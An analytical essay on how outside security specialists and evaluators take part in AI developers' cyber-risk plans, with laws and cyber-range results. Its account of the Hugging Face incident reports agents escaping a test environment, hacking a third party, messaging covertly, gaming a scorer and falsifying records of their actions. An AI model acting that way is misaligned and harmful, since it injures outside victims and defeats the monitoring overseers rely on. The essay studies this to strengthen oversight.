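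### Anthropic's and Meta's promises

Anthropic has used firmer language than OpenAI. In version 2.2 of its policy, it promised to seek input from outside experts as it developed and carried out its assessments of models and safeguards. It also promised to engage with experts on cyber operations. This second promise came closer to involving experts in drafting, because Anthropic had not yet set its thresholds for cyber operations.

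Anthropic then dropped cyber operations from version 3.0. The experts may have told it that a threshold was unnecessary, it may have consulted them and overruled them, or it may have narrowed its definition of catastrophe without asking them. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said which of these happened. Readers would learn more from that explanation than from another general acknowledgement of expert advice.

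Meta identifies threats partly through workshops, "including external subject matter experts where relevant". The workshops would count as consultation on the drafting if they affected the outcomes on which Meta bases its framework. But Meta decides when outside experts are relevant, and the phrase doesn't show that an outside security specialist has ever attended.

One of Meta's changes in April 2026 looks like something an outside security specialist might suggest, but Meta didn't explain it. Meta's break-in scenario no longer assumes a fully patched network. People who defend networks know that they are rarely fully patched. Meta's own security staff know this too, so the change could have come from them.

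Google and Microsoft also refer to outside advice in general terms. Both draw on the Frontier Model Forum too, but much of the expertise behind its cyber report came from its member companies, whose staff are outsiders only in that they work for a different developer.

### How to read the silence

A real consultation might leave no public record for ordinary reasons. Government specialists may be unable to discuss what they know about foreign attackers, and companies often ask commercial advisers to sign confidentiality agreements. An adviser may also refuse public credit because it would look like an endorsement of the whole plan, for example if OpenAI had ignored half of their comments on the High threshold.

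OpenAI does name security companies in other settings. More than 100 organisations have signed its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, including the security firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Trail of Bits. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that a firm called Cathedral would help test its own defences, and quoted the firm's chief executive. Signing a letter or testing a company's systems is different from drafting, but these cases show that some security firms are willing to be seen working with OpenAI, so secrecy alone is unlikely to explain why it names nobody who advised on its thresholds.

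My guess is that OpenAI got some outside advice on cyber threats before it issued version 2, because it says its threat models use such advice and it had well-connected people to ask. Outside specialists are much less likely to have reviewed the wording of the thresholds line by line, since a company would probably want credit for that. I am inferring this from what OpenAI chose to publish, and one adviser's account of having marked up a draft would overturn it.

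OpenAI has another chance to consult outside cybersecurity specialists while it rewrites the Preparedness Framework, a revision covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The specialists can now cite what Astra did to a hardened browser and an operating system, evidence that didn't exist when OpenAI wrote the framework's beta version.

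## What do outside specialists do once a plan exists?

Outside specialists leave a much clearer public record after a developer adopts its plan. In 2026, they tested models, looked for ways around safeguards, reviewed risk reports, investigated incidents and helped check developers' own defences. Their work led to fixes and contributed to at least one company's account of what had gone wrong.

| Role and 2026 case | Who chooses the outsiders | Who pays | Access | Publication | What the findings can change |
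|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model: Irregular on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Unclear | The model | Irregular published its results | The model's risk rating |
| Red teaming safeguards: Anthropic's bug bounties | Anthropic sets the terms | Anthropic | The product | Unclear | The safeguards |
| Reviewing a risk report: METR on Anthropic's | Anthropic, with its trustees' approval since April | METR's policy is to take no fee | The report, at least | METR published a review | The risk assessment |
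| Investigating an incident: METR and Redwood Research on Hugging Face | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Transcripts, messages and staff | A public report, with OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI's understanding of the causes |
| Securing the developer: CrowdStrike and Cathedral for OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's defences |

### Testing models before release

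Test results help a developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they don't change the threshold. If Irregular had seen Astra break into fully hardened targets, OpenAI would have had stronger evidence for a Critical rating, though the definition of Critical in use since April 2025 would have stayed the same.

OpenAI decides case by case whether to ask for outside tests, so contractors see only the models it chooses to share. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so it has fewer commercial ties, but it also needs a developer's cooperation to examine a model before release.

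Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model often come too late. The Hugging Face incident supports this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was used only for research and the company did not intend to release it, so a tester who waited for the release version would never have seen it.

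Apollo, which evaluates AI models, gives two more reasons for closer evaluation. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot check those. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to offer the closer evaluation it recommends, but its point about procedures holds regardless.

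Outside tests can also go wrong. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK institute and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Developers therefore need rules for how outsiders run dangerous tests as well as for what to do with the results.

### Red teaming safeguards

Anthropic's public bug bounty programmes pay people who report weaknesses. Participants don't need to see the company's internal files, because they attack the same product a criminal would.

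In October 2024, Anthropic posted safeguard plans on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), describing how it would respond to such reports. Staff would patch the weakness, or adjust the model's instructions if they could not patch it immediately. They would also retrain the classifiers that filter requests and answers. Under these plans, which Anthropic called non-binding, a successful attack would normally lead Anthropic to change the safeguard but not the policy, unless it concluded that a whole type of safeguard could not work.

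### Reviewing a risk report

METR did several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports in the year to October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a reviewer judges an argument the developer has already made, for example that its models add little risk. The reviewer can show that the argument is weak, but only Anthropic's board can change the policy behind it.

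The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve reviewers is a useful check because Anthropic might otherwise pick sympathetic ones, although the company still makes the selection. Anthropic also has to brief the trustees regularly, which should help them judge when to request a review.

People with no formal role have had a more visible effect on the policy's wording. After readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, Anthropic rewrote both in version 3.1. It made its threshold for AI research more precise and clarified the statement about its freedom to pause. Anthropic says neither edit significantly changed the substance. Still, a security specialist could challenge a vague word such as "hardened" in another company's plan in the same way.

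### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, which is its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

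The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages the agents sent one another. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

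The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Around 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway.

METR also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. It saw only small-scale tests of this, apparently aimed at an automated scorer and not at people. But many safeguards rely on records of what a model has done, so a plan that relies on monitoring needs a way to check that those records are accurate.

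### What the investigators could not cover

OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start date as July 7, and nearly all the material the investigators read dates from then or later. The review's scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19.

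The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the remedies it planned. A reviewer would have to examine all three to judge whether OpenAI's plan had worked. OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. That failure to pass on a warning may matter more for future plans than anything the agents wrote to one another, and readers have only OpenAI's account of it.

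METR could publish its findings, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. As a safeguard, METR could state at the top of that version whether any important redaction remained unexplained, and it stated that none did.

METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some of its choices in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Investigators who depend on invitations will always face this problem, even if they aren't paid.

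Some readers objected to the terms. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one complained that the investigators had relied on AI to analyse the transcripts, including a model involved in the misconduct. Another replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first data was insufficient. Both points are fair. The extra visits improved the evidence a good deal, but the investigation still did not cover the excluded questions.

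METR itself had called for a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thinks a full investigation should also examine which training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes, and it expects this to take weeks or months. A short investigation is worth holding first because it can establish the basic facts sooner, but it doesn't remove the need for a full one.

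### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* presents a plan of action with four parts:

- **Securing research systems.** OpenAI is isolating risky tests more strictly, limiting their internet access and building tools to shut them down quickly.
- **Monitoring models' reasoning and actions.** It wants monitoring to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.
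- **Training models to behave as intended.** It is setting levels of misbehaviour at which staff must contain a model or correct it before the next training run.
- **Responding to incidents.** It is defining which warning signs staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who can stop a run or approve its return.

The last part comes closest to a change in planning, because it would address the missed warning from May. OpenAI is adding these rules to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood did not check that claim because safeguards were out of scope.

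It is uncertain how much the outside investigators influenced these changes. METR writes that its work partly informed OpenAI's report. OpenAI had also received two earlier versions of METR's findings before it announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

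In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI promised to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and the technical report confirms that its remedies went through this internal review. As for revising the framework, OpenAI says only that it intends "to involve external organizations" as its approach develops, without naming them or saying whether they will see a draft. This is still the most direct sign so far that outsiders might have a part in the next version.

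Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that by early October, METR was also investigating the incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Investigating both companies helps this small organisation compare them, but the overlap also shows how few groups do this work.

### Securing the developer's own systems

METR and Redwood study how AI models behave. For the more conventional security work, OpenAI turned to outside advisers including CrowdStrike, a large security company, to "validate our understanding" of the incident. A firm that regularly investigates break-ins may notice something the victim's own staff missed. But OpenAI does not say whether CrowdStrike disagreed with anything, and CrowdStrike's checks are less useful to the public than a report under its own name would be.

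Cathedral's testing of OpenAI's defences is another example of work done once a plan exists. If the firm broke in, OpenAI would presumably fix the weakness and might tighten its security controls. OpenAI could do both without asking Cathedral which cyber abilities should count as High or Critical.

Outside evaluators need the same attention to security, because they hold access that attackers want. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its API keys, which let software use an AI model. METR noticed an unexplained rise in use and traced it to a researcher's compromised personal computing instance. It cut off the researcher's access and told the AI company concerned. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings. The thief appears to have stolen only that key, but an evaluator with an employee's access to a developer would have much more that attackers could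 steal.

### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged to do the same. Later that month, leading developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

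Anthropic has since made a more substantial arrangement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as the staff who assess Anthropic's models for risk. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. Exceptions include customer data, privileged legal communications and the models' architecture, which Anthropic is reluctant to reveal to people who may also work with its competitors.

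METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. METR had weaker terms for the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

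Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm with a large cybersecurity business. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and according to Clubic it also expects them not to depend on that company financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group.

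Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, a standard Accenture does not meet. Accenture may still find real problems, but findings that favour Anthropic will be easier to trust if they come from METR. Anthropic acknowledges that rules on funding and access remain unsettled.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October, it fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak, which would make it harder for evaluators who rely on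 staff to learn about problems.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase and says it fulfills the company's commitments under the White House accord. The accord requires less than Altman promised, so OpenAI could plausibly have met it without keeping his promise.

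Embedded evaluators could influence a plan more than earlier testers did, because they can watch how a company applies it. They might learn that staff interpret "hardened" more loosely than the public assumes, and report this before the company next revises the plan. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence a developer's decisions.

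Apollo's principles concern AI models that secretly work against their developers, and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was about the agents' conduct. Knowing how a model deceives its monitors is different from knowing how criminals attack a power company, so a developer with many good evaluators could still need a security specialist to advise on its cyber thresholds.

### Customers, partners and signatories

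OpenAI deals with many more security specialists as users of its products. Its programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue offers OpenAI's general models with some adjustments for defensive work, while Red includes specialised models that refuse fewer requests.

On an OpenAI test of advanced cybersecurity requests, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% with Red access, while the general GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% with Blue access. An earlier specialised model completed 57.3%, and OpenAI says the improvement addressed security researchers' complaints about persistent refusals.

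Customers influenced a product in this case. OpenAI made a model more useful to approved defenders, but it didn't change the ability that counts as High or Critical. The researchers also had an obvious interest in fewer refusals. They may well have been right, but someone who advises on the plan also has to consider what happens if a malicious person gets control of an approved account.

The contractual terms mostly set conditions on customers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* bars customers from sharing or selling their access, and from testing systems without the owner's explicit permission. OpenAI decides who qualifies and can withdraw access. These terms of use are sensible for a dangerous tool, but they give customers no right to comment on OpenAI's risk framework.

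Partners have a closer commercial relationship with OpenAI. Under the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, approved companies can build OpenAI's cyber models into the security products and services they sell, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that the partners announced in August 2026 include 16 major security vendors. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare among them.

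Signing a public statement takes even less involvement. OpenAI published its open letter on cyber defence on August 27, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports more than 150 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, several large banks and Hugging Face.

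The letter's signatories call on every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and on governments to pay for the defence of essential services. They ask AI developers to provide model access, money and practical help, and to share credible assessments of the threat. The letter contains no capability thresholds or rules for holding back a model. OpenAI invites other organisations to apply to sign and lists those it approves. An organisation can join after the text is finished, so its name on the list shows only that it supports the letter.

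One company can have several of these roles. CrowdStrike sells products that use OpenAI's models, signed the letter, and helped OpenAI check its account of the Hugging Face incident. It plainly has the knowledge to advise on a cyber threshold, and OpenAI could easily ask it to, but none of these roles shows that OpenAI did. CrowdStrike would also be an outside adviser but not an independent one, because the two companies do business together.

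## What does the law require about outside experts?

Neither the state AI safety laws in the table below nor the European Union's code of practice requires a developer to consult an outside specialist when writing its cyber-risk plan. Their requirements mostly apply once a plan exists. A developer may have to publish the plan, describe its use of outside evaluators, let outsiders test its models or hire an auditor.

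| Law or code | In effect from | Must it publish a plan that covers cyberattacks? | Must outsiders help write it? | Must outsiders test or audit? | Must it disclose who they were? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 1, 2026 | Yes | No | No, but it must describe its approach | No |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | August 2, 2025, for the underlying rules | It must write one, but may publish only a summary | No | Yes, they must test, with two exceptions | To EU officials |
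| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Yes | No | No, but it must describe its approach in detail | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; plan and audit from 2028 | Yes | No | Yes, an annual audit | Yes for the audit staff, subject to redactions |
| California's SB 813 (voluntary for developers) | January 1, 2027 | No | No | No | No |

The main duties in the first California act and in the New York and Illinois laws apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

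### California's duty to describe

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the California act's main duties. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the protection of unreleased model weights.

One of the ten is "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and how well the safeguards work, which involves testing rather than drafting. Another is how the developer updates the framework, but the act doesn't mention outsiders there. A company can therefore comply by describing a process that involves only its own staff, such as the one OpenAI's legal team runs for its Frontier Governance Framework.

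Even the testing requirement is light. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that never used an outside tester could comply by saying so.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary, which can be in the system card, of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing the risks. It doesn't have to name the evaluators, so it could presumably describe one as just "an external security firm".

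Two other duties could affect drafting indirectly. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must explain why it made the change, but not who suggested it. That is more than OpenAI did in 2025, when it reworded both of its cyber thresholds without explanation. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate documents to comply with the act, so it is less clear that changing their voluntary policies would trigger the same duty.

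The developer must also comply with whatever it has written. If a company promises in its legal framework to ask outside security specialists about its thresholds, that voluntary promise becomes enforceable. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But this gives a company's lawyers a good reason to write "may" where a safety team would have written "will". For example, OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" outside input does not require it to do so.

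The act also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it carries out its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would be taking a legal risk if it invented an expert review, but probably not if it truthfully credited "external experts" without giving details.

### Which cyberattacks the state laws cover

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must have done one of a few listed things. Giving expert-level help with weapons counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

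On a natural reading, the cyberattack part of the definition excludes attacks that a person directs at every stage, even if a model wrote the exploits. It would exclude, for example, a criminal's attack of this kind on a chain of hospitals, even if more than 50 patients died. Most developers' cyber thresholds do cover help for human attackers, as does OpenAI's compliance document, but they include it by choice. A developer could comply with these laws by planning only for attacks that a model carries out by itself.

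Illinois counts intangible property, which might include destroyed data. New York excludes a fall in a company's share value, which is often one of the more visible costs of a major break-in.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and the negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's list of subjects almost word for word. One difference is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, including its use of third parties. That wording would make it easier for a regulator to reject a single vague sentence about outside experts.

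Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but the final version omits it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps use this power to make developers name the outsiders they worked with. Forcing them to consult anyone would be harder to justify, since the power concerns information.

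### The EU code and its exceptions

The EU has the strongest rule on testing. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. Cyber offence is one of the risks every signatory must assess.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in other ways that it meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Those requirements have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it until August 2, 2026.

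A signatory may skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, the first exception depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. This is a weak test of hacking ability, because two models could both get full marks on an exploit benchmark, as Astra did, even if only one could break into a hardened system.

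The second exception is more reasonable, because few groups can do this work and a company may find none to hire. But it also makes the rule weakest in the areas with the fewest experts.

The code comes closer than the state laws to requiring companies to record outside input. A signatory must describe in its framework whether, and by what process, outside actors such as governments influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. This requirement covers advice on a release but not on the plan's wording. A signatory may interview experts to gather information about a risk, but it can use other methods instead, such as reviewing the literature.

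Signatories send their frameworks and their reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must include any available reports from external evaluators and explain their choice of evaluator. Officials should therefore learn who tested a model even if the public doesn't.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Of the three state laws, only the Illinois law requires independent audits of developers' compliance. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), confirms that the California and New York laws do not. Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

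The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has fairly strict rules on auditor independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It is unclear how the ban on financial interests would apply to a firm like Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models and also runs a joint business group with the company. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might limit it to shares and similar stakes or extend it to business partnerships.

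The auditor must be able to see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may insist that auditors read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then has to report on:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law;
- any material departures from it and the reasons for them;
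- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- who worked on the audit, how they did it and what conflicts of interest they had.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns allow. Readers should therefore usually be able to find out who the auditors were. No other law or code in the table requires this much public disclosure.

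An audit of this kind could reveal that a company ignored its own plan. After the Hugging Face incident, an auditor could have asked whether OpenAI had followed its procedures for internal use, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation. An audit is less likely to reveal that a plan is badly written. If a developer defines its cyber threshold so loosely that no model ever reaches it, an auditor could find that the company applied the threshold and complied.

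An audit firm must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't need anyone who has defended a network or investigated a break-in.

Illinois will let a developer comply with its act by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and that the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

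The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, so no developer could have faced a penalty under either by mid-November 2026. Until January 2027, only California's attorney general and the European Commission can use their enforcement powers.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California bills on September 9, 2026, both about the people who check AI companies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as qualified to assess an AI system's risks.

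The second law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria, according to the final text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. In a press release, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

Developers still have some incentive to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards as relevant evidence, although the audit won't settle the case. An earlier draft offered developers much stronger protection, according to the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time of the injury, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

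In that draft, private bodies would also have set the requirements for certification, after showing the state how they would deal with cybersecurity and other high-impact risks. This would have given outsiders more influence over developers than a consulted expert has. But the bodies would have depended on developers choosing them for certification, so they might have competed by offering lenient terms. The legislature dropped the idea.

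The final law's duty to consult falls on the agency, which must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups will advise on standards for auditors, not on any company's cyber thresholds. The agency may invite cybersecurity specialists, but the law doesn't require it to.

The agency must also be able to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend a verification organisation. The theft of METR's API key shows why this rule is sensible.

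### The executive order and the White House accord

Participation under the federal executive order of June 2, 2026, is voluntary, so the order doesn't require a developer to seek outside advice on its plan.

The companies that signed the White House accord of September 29 agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Like the Illinois law, the accord gives outsiders a role in checking a company's work, but no state or federal law backs the promise. OpenAI says it has already met its commitments under the accord. In Illinois, by contrast, an outside auditor will have to judge whether a developer has complied with the law, and the developer will have to publish the auditor's report, with any redactions the law allows.

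### Describing, auditing and consulting

California and New York require companies to describe outside involvement, which gives the public information, but a company that involves nobody can still comply. An audit requirement guarantees that an outsider looks at the company's conduct, though only after the company has chosen the thresholds the auditor judges it against.

Lawmakers could create a duty to consult by adapting wording they already use. California requires its own agency to convene experts and report what they found, and Illinois requires developers to publish who audited them and what conflicts of interest the auditors had. Applied together to drafting, these rules would require a developer to show its proposed cyber thresholds to outside security specialists before adopting them, and to publish who the specialists were, what they advised and which advice it rejected. The developer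 could leave sensitive details out of the published version, as all three state laws already allow.

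## Would independent specialists make the plans better?

Independent specialists could probably improve developers' cyber thresholds, mainly by helping to replace vague words with testable conditions. They have less to offer on other parts of a plan, because someone can know how attacks work without knowing how much risk a company may impose on other people.

Independent specialists could help word thresholds such as OpenAI's High more clearly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from simulated attacks, and whether those results meet the High threshold depends heavily on how one reads OpenAI's wording.

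### Does a 32-step attack count as High?

A model can reach High if it automates "end-to-end" attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or if it can find and use "operationally relevant" flaws automatically. Someone who tests company networks for a living would have questions about this wording:

- Does a "reasonably hardened" target have staff watching for intruders, or only recent patches and sensible passwords?
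- Does an "end-to-end" operation start outside the victim's network, or on a machine the attacker already controls?
- Is a flaw "operationally relevant" if it resembles the ones intruders use, or must the model find it in a real system where nobody planted it?
- How skilled is the person using the model, and how much may they help?
- How often does the attack have to succeed?

The threshold doesn't specify any of these. When OpenAI explained in September 2026 what Critical means, it replaced "hardened" with "well-protected", which is easier to read but no more precise.

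In AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, a model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps in nine milestones, including scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

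The practice network, called a range, had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The attack began with the intruder already having access to the network. In July, AISI reported that its ranges still had no defenders.

Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's threshold doesn't apply to it. If it did, the verdict would depend on the reading:

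| Reading of the threshold | April version: 3 of 10 | May version: 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A weakly defended network is enough, and so is one success | High | High |
| A weakly defended network is enough, but most attempts must succeed | Not High | High |
| A weakly defended network is enough, but nine in ten attempts must succeed | Not High | Not High |
| The attack must start outside the network | Unknown | Unknown |
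| The target must have defenders who respond | Unknown | Unknown |
| The model must find flaws that nobody planted | Unknown | Unknown |
| A person with little hacking skill must be able to run the attack | Unknown | Unknown |

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise cut-off. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that luck could explain the difference, but the newer version was probably better because it also solved a second range that no model had solved before.

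The required success rate also depends on the target's defences. With a 30% chance on each independent attempt, a model has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵). Extra attempts cost only money on a network without alarms, but on a monitored network the first failure may alert the defenders and end the attack. Somebody with experience of real intrusions would therefore want to choose the success rate and define "hardened" together.

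OpenAI partly made up for the vague wording by being cautious. It began treating models as High in February 2026, two months before AISI reported that any model had finished The Last Ones. But a less cautious company could have waited under the same wording.

### What specialists added to the next range

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the results on the hardest range, which has no planted attack route. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build that range and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

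With that help, AISI could define "hardened" concretely. Zero Energy separates its corporate, management and research systems. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on individual machines. The model starts with network access but no login details for the company's systems, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

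GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had rated Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical, so the results on the range matched its own assessment of the two models. AISI gave the agents only the objective, and they devised new techniques to reach it, which closely resembles the second criterion for Critical. Until then, the evidence that Astra could defeat hardened targets had come mostly from OpenAI.

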